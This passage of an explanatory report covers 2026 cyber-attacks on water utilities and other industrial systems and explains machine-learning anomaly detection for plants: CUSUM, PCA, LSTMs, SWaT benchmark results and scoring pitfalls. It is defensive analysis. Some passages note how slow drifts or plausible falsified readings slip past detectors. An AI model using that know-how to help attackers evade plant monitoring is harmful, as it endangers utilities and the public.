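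- On 26 August Kovacs (2026), in *CISA: Over 100 Internet-Exposed Water Systems Targeted in July Cyberattacks*, reported the federal agency's own figure.
- On 7 October Greig wrote of hundreds of systems in at least 12 states.

Part of the growth must come from utilities discovering or admitting attacks late. The counts also measure different things. Minnesota counted a system once investigators confirmed malicious activity in its technology, whether or not the attack affected anyone's water supply. The number of towns that lost pressure or pumping is therefore smaller than any of these totals, and nobody seems to have published it. The United States has about 50,000 water systems that serve residents all year, so even 500 victims would be 1% of them. But Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, told McLaughlin that he could not recall an earlier case with so many simultaneous targets and effects on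 operations.

Iran is the main suspect, but the public evidence is incomplete. The timing, targets and equipment all fit the campaign described in the July advisory. At the start of August, American intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible but had not reached a definite conclusion. By 10 August they blamed the Revolutionary Guard for the Minnesota attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026). President Trump blamed Minnesota's government instead. McLaughlin reported on 12 August that CyberAv3ngers had not claimed credit, while CSIS says that it did. A claim from the group would be weak evidence anyway, since it gains from looking more capable than it is.

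### The second wave, and attacks later in the year

A second wave of attacks followed shortly after the first in July and went almost unnoticed for months. In November an online persona called American Reckoning released files about the attacks. Dragos examined the files, judged them genuine and used them to reconstruct what had happened. NPR's *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds* (2026), published on 9 December, reports Dragos's finding that attackers reached thousands of industrial devices in more than two dozen countries across the whole July campaign, in oil and gas and manufacturing as well as water.

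The second wave used new malware, which Dragos named TURNTAG. It communicates directly with a type of controller exposed to the internet, without needing a stolen password. The first wave mostly locked operators out, but the second altered settings to disable alarms and push equipment towards its limits. Operators notice a lockout at once, but they notice an altered setting only if they happen to check it and remember the old value. This probably explains much of the delay in discovering the second wave.

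Dragos describes TURNTAG as unsophisticated and thinks the attackers understood little about the processes they were interfering with. It calls the group Struvite and has not tied it to any country. The group's methods overlap with those of CyberAv3ngers, but Dragos treats the two as separate. The headline figure calls for caution because the trail began with files that a hacker persona chose to publish, and because Dragos sells security monitoring to industrial companies. More importantly, the figure counts devices the attackers reached, whether or not any machines were damaged. There is no evidence that either wave made anyone's water dangerous.

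Attacks in other sectors continued through the year. One put a small British generator out of service, a loss that a grid can normally absorb. In October and November the targets included refrigeration controllers, and NPR also mentions attacks on equipment aboard commercial ships. Dragos has no evidence connecting either set of attacks to the July campaign.

Refrigeration is an unusual target because the process is slow and the contents may spoil while the equipment survives intact. In a supermarket, an attack would waste food. Blood banks keep red blood cells at roughly 2 to 6 °C and have to discard units that have been too warm for too long. An attacker who raised a temperature set point there could cause a shortage without damaging the equipment. If a separate thermometer raised the alarm, staff would have until the blood warmed up to respond.

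### Has anyone died?

No publicly documented death has resulted from any cyber-attack that manipulated a physical process, including the incidents above. The attacks on cars and insulin pumps described earlier were demonstrations by researchers.

At least one attack has injured people. In January 2008, a 14-year-old in the Polish city of Łódź converted a television remote control into a device that switched the points on the tram tracks. He could send false commands to an actuator without access to a computer network. Four trams carrying passengers derailed and 12 people were hurt, according to police statements at the time. Most of the larger attacks since then have hit equipment with few people nearby.

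Deaths linked to hospital IT outages are a separate category. In those cases, criminals slowed care by encrypting ordinary computers to extort money, but nobody tampered with a ventilator or a pump.

The first case to attract wide attention was in Düsseldorf, where ransomware disabled the university hospital's computers in September 2020 and the hospital stopped accepting emergency patients. An ambulance had to take a 78-year-old woman with a damaged aorta to Wuppertal, about 30 km away, which delayed her treatment by about an hour, and she died. Prosecutors in Cologne opened an investigation into negligent homicide, and many newspapers reported her death as the first from a cyber-attack. After two months the prosecutors concluded that she had been so ill that she would probably have died anyway, and dropped that part of the case.

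The evidence is stronger for an attack in London. On 3 June 2024 ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several large hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments. They also could not match blood types at the usual speed, so the health service appealed for donors of type O blood, which doctors can give to most patients. In June 2025 King's College Hospital confirmed that one patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found that a long wait for a blood test result, caused by the attack, was one of several contributing factors. It is probably not possible to reach a firmer conclusion about a single patient who was already ill.

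Statistics can get round that difficulty. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), the health economists McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay compared patients who were already in American hospitals when ransomware struck with similar patients at other times and in other hospitals. They estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, from 2016 to 2021. The estimate depends on a fairly small number of attacks and leaves out patients with other insurance. If it is even roughly right, dozens of people have died because of attacks that locked office computers, whereas no deaths are on record from the manipulation of industrial machines.

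I would not take much comfort from that zero.

Triton's operators had access to the safety controllers of a working petrochemical plant, but an error in their own code stopped them. The July attackers disabled alarms on processes they did not understand. Luck helped limit the harm in both cases, as did sound engineering and alert staff.

### Skill and exposure

The attacks fall roughly into two groups by the skill they required. Stuxnet, Industroyer and Triton each needed software written for particular equipment, and the attackers had months or years and probably a government's money. Such malware is still rare. Dragos counts TURNTAG as only the tenth kind since 2010.

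Most recent victims had left controllers open to the internet, often with a default password or none, which made the attacks much easier. CISA found that the water systems hit in July commonly had a controller connected directly to a cellular modem, according to a statement quoted in CPO Magazine's *CISA: A Coordinated Cyber Attack by Suspected Iranian Hackers Affected Over 100 Water Systems*. Utilities fit these modems so that staff can check a remote pump without driving to it. Ryan Pearson of Dragos told NPR that disrupting industrial equipment at scale "now depends on exposure, not skill", and advances in AI are making it even easier.

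Pearson's claim holds for disruption but fits the evidence on lasting damage less well. The attacks on exposed controllers have mostly caused hours of lost service and some weeks of extra work. In the clearest cases of wrecked machinery, at Natanz and the German steelworks, the intruders had gained access to an internal network.

The known attacks are also a biased sample. Attackers who scan the internet for open controllers reach only those controllers, and they tend to announce themselves, which makes them easier to count than intruders who stay hidden. American officials say that Volt Typhoon, a group they link to China, has hidden in US infrastructure for years so that it could disrupt it during a conflict. According to daily.dev's summary, Dragos estimates that fewer than 10% of OT networks have any security monitoring, so most plants would have little chance of noticing such a group.

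Closing the exposed connections would have prevented much of the harm in July and requires no new technology. The obstacles are money and staff. Many small utilities leave their security settings to contractors, some of whom use default passwords themselves. In 2023 the EPA tried to make states audit the cybersecurity of water utilities, but withdrew the requirement after three states and some industry groups sued. Only about 420 utilities belong to WaterISAC, less than 1% of the utilities that serve residents all year. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had deliberately kept remote access out of his plant because it would cost too much to update and secure.

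## How can machine learning detect an attack on a physical process?

Most office security software relies heavily on signatures, which are recorded traces of earlier attacks, such as a string of bytes from a known virus. Signatures work against attacks that criminals repeat on thousands of companies, but attacks on plants are too rare and too varied. Some also involve no malware, as when someone switches on a pump through an open control panel. *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2019) reports that conventional intrusion detection does not work well in plants because so few attacks are known. An anomaly detector avoids this problem because it learns only from normal operation.

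A second argument for learned defences is that attackers now change their methods faster. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) expected machine learning to make cyber-attacks faster, larger and stealthier, and to reduce the skill they require. They called the severity of this risk speculative, but recommended using machine learning for defence too, for instance to detect intruders. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) made a similar argument, using power grids as an example, and favoured tools that are hard to turn into weapons, such as threat detectors.

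In August 2026, five US agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, reported that attackers were using AI to write scripts aimed at a widely used family of controllers, and disguising the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. According to their report, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026), AI greatly reduces the time and expertise this takes and helps attackers "adapt to defensive measures". If attackers can quickly and easily write a new script for each target, a signature of the last script won't help much to detect the next one.

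The agencies advise operators to establish a baseline of legitimate behaviour and raise an alarm when something departs from it. This does not require machine learning. At a small waterworks, an engineer could write the baseline as a short list of permitted connections. Machine learning becomes more useful in a plant with hundreds of signals, where nobody could list all the ways they normally vary together.

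### Network traffic

According to *Resilient Machine Learning for Networked Cyber Physical Systems* (Olowononi, Rawat and Liu, 2021), machine learning was first used in computer security for intrusion detection. Many products still analyse network traffic. Such a detector receives a copy of the messages on the plant network and learns which devices communicate, how often, and with what commands.

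Suppose the operator's screen requests the tank's level every second, the historian requests it every ten seconds, and an engineer changes a switching level about twice a year, always from the same laptop. A command to change that switching level from a different computer at three in the morning would break this pattern in several ways. The agencies list similar warning signs, including commands outside maintenance hours and configuration changes that match no work order.

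A model of network traffic can raise an alarm while an intruder is still exploring the network, before anything physical happens. But a command sent from an engineer's own laptop during working hours looks normal, even if an intruder is controlling the laptop from another country. Interference with the sensor itself, such as infrared light aimed at a medical pump, may not produce unusual messages either. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) argues for monitoring both communications and physical measurements, since an attack may show up in only one of them.

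### Predicting the next reading

If a valve opens and the tank below it does not fill, or fills too fast, then the sensor is faulty or somebody has falsified its reading. A physics-based detector turns this into arithmetic. It predicts each reading and calculates the residual, the difference between the reported value and the predicted one:

r(k) = reported(k) − predicted(k)

Here *k* is the sample number. The predictions can come from equations that an engineer wrote or from a model trained on data, as *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* (2020) explains. For the tank, both predict steps of 0.05 m, up when the pump is on and down when it is off.

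The residual reveals the frozen sensor. With the pump on, the model predicts a level of 0.65 m but the sensor reports 0.60 m, so the residual is −0.05 m. An ordinary alarm on the level would not catch this, because 0.6 m is a normal level.

The simplest test would raise an alarm whenever the size of the residual exceeded a threshold. This fails at the tank because the pump sometimes switches off just after a sample. The model then predicts a rise of 0.05 m but the level falls by almost 0.05 m, which gives a residual of nearly 0.10 m with no attack. A threshold high enough to avoid this false alarm would miss the frozen sensor, whose residual is only half as large.

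What distinguishes the attack is that its residual persists. The usual way to exploit this is the cumulative sum, often abbreviated to CUSUM:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + |r(k)| − d)

The sum S starts at zero, and the detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. The allowance *d* keeps ordinary noise from pushing S up indefinitely (*A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2019). Taking the maximum with zero keeps S from becoming negative during a long quiet period, which would delay the next alarm.

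Let *d* be 0.02 m and the threshold 0.10 m. An unluckily timed switch of the pump then raises S to at most 0.08 m. S falls by 0.02 m with each accurate prediction after that, so it is back at zero within 40 seconds, before the pump switches again. The frozen sensor gives a different result:

| Time since the freeze | Reported level | Predicted level | Residual | S | Real level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
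| 10 s | 0.60 m | 0.65 m | −0.05 m | 0.03 m | 0.65 m |
| 20 s | 0.60 m | 0.65 m | −0.05 m | 0.06 m | 0.70 m |
| 30 s | 0.60 m | 0.65 m | −0.05 m | 0.09 m | 0.75 m |
| 40 s | 0.60 m | 0.65 m | −0.05 m | 0.12 m | 0.80 m |

The alarm comes after 40 seconds, when the water has just reached the level where the pump should have stopped. The float switch would act 40 seconds later, and without it the tank would overflow 60 seconds after the alarm. That is enough time for someone in the same building to stop the pump, but not for someone across town.

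If the attacker freezes the reading while the pump is off, the residual is +0.05 m and the alarm again comes after 40 seconds, 80 seconds before the tank runs dry. The float switch does not detect this hazard.

Raising either setting reduces false alarms but can delay or prevent the detection of an attack. A threshold of 0.05 m would catch the frozen sensor after 20 seconds, but would sometimes produce a false alarm when the pump switched. With a threshold of 0.20 m, detection would take 70 seconds, leaving ten seconds before the float switch acted. A larger *d* makes the detector less sensitive to noise, but also to slow attacks. If a falsified level drifted from the real one by 0.01 m every ten seconds, the residual would stay below *d* and S would stay at zero.

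Adding up residuals generally works better than judging each one separately. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, calculated how far an attacker could disturb a process without triggering each kind of test, and found that the cumulative sum performed better. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) also describes the cumulative sum as more sensitive to small, persistent deviations.

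### Checking whether readings fit together

A detector can check whether the readings at one moment are consistent with each other, instead of predicting future readings. The oldest common method is principal component analysis (PCA). *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) says that process engineers had established its use for monitoring plants by the early 1990s.

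For example, two numbers can describe each sample from the tank. The first is the state of the pump, with 1 for on and −1 for off. The second is the change in level since the last sample, in units of 0.05 m. Except when the pump switches, a normal sample is either (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Both points lie on a diagonal line, which PCA finds from the data. The position along that line is a single number from which both original numbers can be reconstructed.

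With the frozen sensor, the sample is (1, 0), meaning the pump is on but the level is unchanged. The nearest point on the line is (0.5, 0.5), which would mean a pump half on and a level rising at half speed. The distance between the sample and this reconstruction, called the reconstruction error, is about 0.71. It is zero for a normal sample, and a large error raises the alarm. A real plant might have 50 signals and 25 components instead of two signals and one component, but the method is the same.

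PCA can capture only straight-line relations between signals. An autoencoder, a type of neural network, can also capture curved ones. Its encoder compresses the readings into a smaller set of numbers, and its decoder approximately reconstructs the readings from them. Engineers train it on normal data alone. Because the smaller set can't hold all the information in the readings, the network learns to use the relations between signals to reconstruct them. An attack that breaks those relations makes the reconstruction inaccurate. Kravchik and Shabtai got their best results by compressing the data to half its size, and a plain autoencoder worked better than the more elaborate variants they tried.

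Other methods detect anomalies without reconstructing the data. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the normal data and treats everything outside it as abnormal. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data in two at random values. An unusual sample takes fewer splits to separate from the rest than one surrounded by similar samples, so a low count marks an anomaly. In the tank example, the sample with the pump on and the level unchanged would be alone after about two splits.

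### Sequences

A method that examines one moment at a time ignores the order of events. If an attacker replaces today's readings with yesterday's, the readings at each moment still agree with one another, and only the sequence or a sensor the attacker overlooked can reveal the replay. The simplest remedy is to give the detector several consecutive samples at once, which turns PCA into windowed PCA. A convolutional network also works on stretches of data, applying the same small filter at every point in time.

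A long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries a set of numbers from each sample to the next, and its training determines what information is stored in them. At the tank, they might come to represent how long the pump has been running. The pump normally runs for a minute at a time, so it would be suspicious if it were still on after 70 seconds, whatever the level sensor's reading.

In *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning*, Inoue, Yamagata and colleagues (2017) trained an LSTM to estimate the probability of each new record given all the earlier ones. Their anomaly score is the negative logarithm of that probability. A pump state with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7 to the score, and one with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9. This score suits pumps and valves, which have only a few possible states, better than a residual does.

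Attacks leave different kinds of traces in the sequence. Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026), in *Between Zeros and Ones*, distinguish five:

| Behaviour | What it might look like at the tank |
|---|---|
| Drift | The reported level creeps away from the real one |
| Spike | The reported level jumps by 0.3 m in ten seconds |
| Oscillation | The level rises and falls every few samples |
| Repetition | Yesterday's readings appear again in place of today's |
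| Switching | The pump starts and stops every few seconds |

Repetition alone doesn't prove an attack, because a tank working normally repeats its cycle every two minutes. Operators need to know which kind of abnormal behaviour they are seeing, since a spike may call for an immediate shutdown and a slow drift only for recalibrating a sensor. But telling the behaviours apart is much harder than detecting that something is wrong. On one dataset, a standard classifier reached an F1 of 0.85 (averaged over the classes) when it had to separate attacks from normal operation, and 0.38 when it also had to name the behaviour. Kampourakis and colleagues labelled the behaviours using their own formulas, so the 0.38 is only a rough guide.

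### The SWaT testbed

That dataset comes from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small but fully working treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It produces about five gallons of drinking water a minute in six stages, including chemical dosing, ultrafiltration and reverse osmosis, each with its own PLC. Much of the research on learned detectors relies on SWaT, because real plants rarely publish their data and even more rarely allow researchers to attack them.

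The best-known recording dates from December 2015 and covers 11 days. *DAICS* (2020) lists 25 sensors and 26 actuators, with one record a second. The plant ran normally for seven days, and researchers use the data from those days for training. Over the other four days, the testbed's operators carried out 36 attacks by intercepting messages and changing sensor readings or commands. *SRLR* (Zhou, Sourav and colleagues, 2025) reports 449,919 records in the test data, about 12% of them made during attacks.

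Several of the attacks resemble the one on the tank. In attack 30, the operators fixed the level reading of the first tank at 700 mm and kept its outflow pump running for 20 minutes to drain the tank.

The table compares methods on this recording. Inoue and colleagues produced the first two rows, and Kravchik and Shabtai the others.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
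| One-class SVM | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| PCA | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Autoencoder | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Convolutional network | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Windowed PCA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

PCA, the oldest method, did as well as any of the neural networks, which surprised Kravchik and Shabtai. They suggest that many of the relations between SWaT's signals are linear, so PCA can capture them. PCA also needs far less computing. Training the LSTM took about two weeks, whereas a computer can calculate PCA's exact solution directly. The figure for windowed PCA slightly overstates its performance, because it is the best result from ten window lengths that the researchers tried on the same test data.

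These scores are also less informative than they look because the attacks vary widely in length. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) reports that one attack lasted 598 minutes and all the others less than 30. That attack therefore accounts for about two thirds of all the attack records, so a detector that caught it and missed the other 35 would still have a recall of about 0.66.

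The LSTM came fairly close to this. It detected at least part of 13 of the 36 attacks and missed the other 23, including attack 30. The convolutional network detected 31, though its F1 score is only 0.07 higher. Inoue and colleagues found that their LSTM usually noticed readings stuck at an abnormal value but missed gradual changes and unusual movements of valves and pumps. In attack 30, the level reading was stuck at a plausible value. The operators also held the inlet valve open, so water was flowing in as well as out, which probably made the frozen reading more believable.

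Cumulative sums have worked on SWaT too. Inoue and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Goh and colleagues, who trained an LSTM to predict the first stage's sensor readings and kept a cumulative sum for each sensor. This method detected nine of ten attacks, with four false alarms.

An alarm is more useful if it shows the operator where to look. A detector that keeps a separate residual for each signal can list the signals that departed from the model's predictions. In the first SWaT attack, which opened a valve into a full tank, Kravchik and Shabtai's network flagged the valve, the inflow, the level and the outflow pump. Its output did not show which of these the attacker had manipulated. A controller reacts within milliseconds, but the historian recorded data only once a second, so a cause and its effect often appeared in the same record.

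Zhou and colleagues look for a formula that relates the controller's commands to its sensor readings. An engineer can read the formula, and deriving it does not require the controller's code, which suppliers and state-owned operators often keep secret. The method assumes that the readings are genuine and does not suit controllers with complicated branching logic.

SWaT is a clean, well-instrumented plant with a week of data from undisturbed normal operation. Blakely found that detection rates tend to fall on data from working plants.

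### Adapting to a changing plant

Each of these methods produces a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be to raise an alarm. *PhaseNet++* (2026) follows the common rule of setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores on normal data, so about 1% of normal samples will raise an alarm. With the tank's 8,640 samples a day, that would be about 86 false alarms a day, and operators would soon stop responding. Kravchik and Shabtai instead start from the number of false alarms the plant can accept. They also require the residual to stay above the threshold for some time, which filters out brief disturbances.

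A threshold that suits the plant in January may be wrong by June, because plants change. Suppose the town starts to use more water, and the outflow from the tank rises from 0.010 to 0.015 cubic metres a second. The level now rises 0.025 m in ten seconds with the pump on and falls 0.075 m with it off. The model's predictions are 0.025 m too high every time. This exceeds the allowance *d* by only 0.005 m, but S grows by that amount with each sample and passes 0.10 m within three and a half minutes. The detector then raises repeated false alarms until someone adjusts it.

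Sensors change as well. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) leaves SWaT's chemical analysers out of training because their baselines shifted by as much as 18 standard deviations between recordings. Some changes are deliberate. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that a routine switch between products in a factory can look like an attack unless the model has information about which product is being made.

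An adaptive defence adjusts to such changes by moving its thresholds or retraining its model. A moving threshold follows recent behaviour, for instance by comparing each residual with the average and spread of the past week's residuals. On SWaT, Kravchik and Shabtai got better results when they took these statistics from the test period instead of the training period. Inoue and colleagues saw a much larger effect when they rescaled the sensor readings for their SVM. Its F1 was between 0.2 and 0.3 with the averages and spread of the training week, and almost 0.8 with those of the test days. Both teams had the complete test data. A live detector would probably gain less, because it could use only the readings up to the present.

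Retraining replaces the model itself. For the tank, retraining on a few hours of new data would change *a* from 0.05 to 0.025 and *b* from −0.05 to −0.075, and the false alarms would stop. Engineers can retrain on a schedule or when the data change enough to require it. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest regularly comparing each signal's distribution of values with its distribution in the training data, and retraining if it has changed significantly.

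A defence can also adapt to new attacks. In *Developing a Strong CPS Defender*, Hu, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) update their detector after each round of simulated attacks. They train it further on the samples it misjudged, along with a few stored examples from earlier rounds so that it keeps what it has learned. This avoids retraining from scratch and storing years of records. On attacks held out of training, the detector caught 89 of 103 in a simulated chemical plant and 38 of 44 on a real robot arm. The researchers injected all of these attacks themselves, so the results show that the detector can generalise from some of their attacks to others, but not that it would catch a real intruder, who might do something quite different.

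Retraining on live data is risky because the readings alone often cannot show why the plant has changed. If the tank leaked five litres a second, its level would behave exactly as it did when the town used more water. Retraining would silence the alarm in both cases, which an attacker can exploit.

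## How well do learned detectors work in practice?

On the SWaT testbed, the detectors in the previous section's table reached F1 scores between 0.80 and 0.88. Other papers report scores well over 0.9 on the same recording. Much of the gap comes from how researchers count detections, though better models may explain some of it. Many tests are also easier than any conditions a detector would face in a real plant.

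### Point adjustment

Point adjustment marks every record in a labelled attack as detected if the detector raised an alarm anywhere in that attack. Researchers apply it before calculating precision and recall. According to *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), the original reasoning was that an operator who gets one correct alarm can look at the surrounding data and identify the rest of the attack. This is sensible up to a point, since operators don't need repeated alarms about the same attack, but the method gives an alarm in the ninth hour of a ten-hour attack as much credit as one in the first minute. It also counts one alarm in a long attack as thousands of true alarms, while each false alarm still counts as one.

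*Scale-Robust and Global-Aware Representation Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) scored ten detectors on SWaT with and without the adjustment. It also used a stricter measure, eTaF1, which scores each attack separately so that one long attack can't dominate. The table shows four of the ten detectors. STAGER is the paper's own method.

| Detector | Plain F1 | Point-adjusted F1 | eTaF1 |
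|---|---|---|---|
| MtsCID | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| TSMixer | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| STAGER | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

The percentages behind the first row imply that MtsCID flagged about 40 of the roughly 5,460 attack records and about 76 normal ones. At least one of the 40 must have fallen inside SWaT's ten-hour attack, which makes up about two thirds of the attack records. Point adjustment raised the detections from 40 to about 4,030 and left the false alarms at 76, so precision rose from 0.34 to 0.98. Lee and colleagues allowed each detector to flag at most 0.2% of normal records, and MtsCID would probably have a better plain score with a looser limit. The row is therefore stronger evidence against the scoring method than against MtsCID.

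The adjustment also moves TSMixer to the top of the ranking, although TSMixer's plain F1 is no better than that of k-nearest neighbours, a much older method that measures how far a record is from similar normal ones.

Point adjustment can give a high score to a detector with no skill. A program that ignored the sensors and flagged 1% of SWaT's one-second records at random would flag about 3,950 of the 395,000 normal records. It would also almost certainly flag at least one record in every attack that lasts more than a few minutes, so point adjustment would credit it with nearly all the attack records. Its precision would be about 0.93 and its F1 about 0.96, compared with an F1 of 0.02 without the adjustment.

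Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, got a point-adjusted F1 of 0.89 from random scores on artificial data, reproducing a result from 2022. Researchers have proposed several replacement measures since then, and Lyu tested eleven of them on six benchmarks, not including SWaT. None gave a random detector a high score on a single run, but some did if the researcher ran it repeatedly and reported the best result. With one popular measure, the best of three random runs scored within 10% of the best real detector on a quarter of the data series in the main benchmark. Measures based on precision and recall were much less prone to this problem.

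Point adjustment is still in use. *DARTs* (2025) reports only point-adjusted results, and the "F1" column in *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) is point-adjusted. The second paper also reports a stricter version, which requires an alarm within the first five time steps of an attack.

### Tests that are too easy

Researchers often split a recording's records randomly into training and test data. This works for photographs of unrelated objects, but successive records from a plant are nearly identical. If the historian recorded the tank's level every second, neighbouring records would differ by about 5 mm. If a random 80% of the records were used for training, 96% of the test records would have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. A model could then score well by recognising near-copies of its training records, without learning how the tank behaves.

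*ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 surveys of the field and found that random splits of this kind recur. Only seven of the surveys fully addressed how researchers had divided their data, and none covered tests on a live stream of readings.

The obvious remedy is to train on the earlier part of a recording and test on the later part. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, did this for one of their eleven detectors and used mixed records for the other ten. They call the time-ordered test stricter and warn against comparing the two sets of scores directly. But the later part of a recording may contain very few kinds of attack. In *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a water-quality dataset covering about 25 hours, replayed readings are the only kind of attack in the last fifth. *AquaSense-ICS*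 also defines a test that leaves one type of attack out of the training data at a time and looks for that type in the whole recording.

The choice of threshold can also make a test easier. Lee and colleagues set each detector's threshold to maximise its eTaF1, which requires knowing when the attacks happened. This is fair for comparing detectors, but a plant with no recorded attacks has to set the threshold from normal data alone, and its detector will usually do worse.

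Good scores on one testbed also carry over poorly to others. STAGER's plain F1 fell from 0.87 on SWaT to 0.72 on WADI, a water distribution testbed in Singapore, and to 0.55 on HAI, which couples real equipment to a simulated power plant. The corresponding figures for k-nearest neighbours were 0.78, 0.23 and 0.10. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports a similar drop for another method, from 0.83 on SWaT to 0.62 on WADI, and attributes it partly to three WADI attacks whose effects were smaller than the sensors' normal noise.

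Researchers rely heavily on these testbeds because they have few alternatives. Kampourakis and colleagues identified 83 datasets used in research on industrial security. About half describe office networks or consumer devices, to which the levels of a plant network don't apply. Only 15.7% of the 83 came from systems in operation.

### New attacks and ordinary changes

The main argument for learned detectors is that they can catch attacks nobody has seen before. *A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) tested this claim on data from a laboratory gas pipeline with a pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. The data contained 35 types of attack in seven categories. Kus, Wolsing and colleagues trained three published classifiers, which learn from labelled attacks, on six of the categories and tested them on the seventh.

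Detection rates often fell sharply when the training data left out the type of attack being tested. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, caught 97.8% of malicious changes to parameters when it had trained on such changes, and 2.2% when it had not. A model related to the LSTM fell from 90.3% to 6.3% on commands that changed the state of the equipment. Both models still caught practically all attacks that misused the protocol's function codes. The classifiers also recognised false pressure readings they had not trained on if the values were absurd, such as zero or 6.9 × 10³¹, but mostly missed plausible ones. An attacker who wants the controller to act on a false reading would probably choose a plausible one.

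Detectors trained only on normal data do not depend on a list of known attacks, but they generally catch less and raise more false alarms, as Kus and colleagues note. The robot-arm experiment mentioned earlier suggests that continued training helps. Hu and colleagues report that their regularly updated detector caught nearly three times as many test attacks as the best detector trained only once.

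A detector can also fail when nobody attacks, as the tank's detector did when the town began to use more water. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) measured how much performance an update can restore, using the probability that a detector gives a random attack record a higher score than a random normal one. For one neural network on WADI, an update raised this probability by 0.335, which suggests that the original model fitted the later data badly. The update made no clear difference on SWaT.

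Changing the network can have the same effect. *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (2026) describes a simulation in which researchers at RWTH Aachen University replaced a plant's cables with wireless links without changing the process. When the wireless channel was poor, the average time between messages hardly changed, but the times varied much more. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* explains that this variation is enough to cause false alarms in detectors that expect messages at regular intervals. The same researchers tried a detector based on a large language model on SWaT. It ran out of memory when given the whole process, and it raised alarms almost constantly when given one part at a time. They tested one design on one computer with 96 GB of memory, and a larger model might do better.

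### False alarms over a year

Attacks are so rare that even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. The tank's detector makes a decision every ten seconds, or 3,153,600 a year. Suppose it raises an alarm in 0.1% of normal intervals and catches 95% of attack intervals. In a year with a single ten-minute attack, which covers 60 intervals:

- False alarms: 3,153,540 × 0.001 ≈ 3,154.
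- True alarms: 60 × 0.95 = 57.
- Precision: 57 / (57 + 3,154) ≈ 1.8%.

Operators would get eight or nine false alarms a day, and in most years none of them would be real. For half the alarms to be real in a year with an attack, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 55,000.

The problem of false alarms is hard to see in published results because the testbeds are under attack so much of the time. STAGER's precision on SWaT was 0.98, but attacks took up 12% of that recording. The detector wrongly flagged about 0.19% of the normal records. If it had the same error rates at a plant with one ten-minute attack a year, its precision would be below 1%.

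An operator would not investigate 57 alarms about one attack separately, so it makes sense to group alarms that closely follow each other into a single incident. The effect depends on how the false alarms are spread out. If each comes alone, grouping leaves 3,154 false incidents and one real one, so only 0.03% of incidents are real. If false alarms come in runs of 30, each run caused by a five-minute disturbance, there are about 105 false incidents a year. About 1% of incidents are then real, which is still a smaller share than before grouping, but a person can manage two investigations a week.

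Operators can also ignore an alarm until it has lasted for three intervals in a row. Three false alarms in a row would occur about once in 300 years if false alarms were independent, but they are not, because a drifting sensor or a change in demand can keep a detector in alarm for hours. Waiting also delays the response. With the frozen sensor, the tank's detector first raised an alarm after 40 seconds. The third alarm would come after 60, which leaves 20 seconds before the float switch acts. For these reasons, Kampourakis and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the number of false alarms per unit of time and the delay before detection, as well as F1.

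### Finding the manipulated sensor

An operator who receives an alarm has to find its cause, and many detectors can rank the plant's signals by how much each contributed to the alarm. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, tested whether these rankings identify the sensor or actuator that the attacker manipulated. They used five detectors and 156 manipulations: 43 from SWaT, 24 from WADI and 89 they created in a simulated chemical plant. The simplest method ranks signals by the size of their prediction errors when the alarm first sounds. For attacks that the detector caught, the table shows how often the manipulated signal ranked first or in the top ten.

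| Detector | Ranked first | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Linear prediction from each signal's own past | 8% | 35% |
| PASAD, a statistical method | 18% | 47% |
| LSTM | 24% | 66% |
| GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM | 30% | 72% |
| Convolutional network | 39% | 68% |

Earlier work by Kravchik and Shabtai had looked more promising because their method located eight of ten SWaT attacks, but they examined only a selection of the attacks. Fung and colleagues also adapted eight attribution methods, which are more elaborate than the simple ranking and estimate how much each input influenced the detector's output. The three best did worse than the simple ranking when applied at the moment of the alarm.

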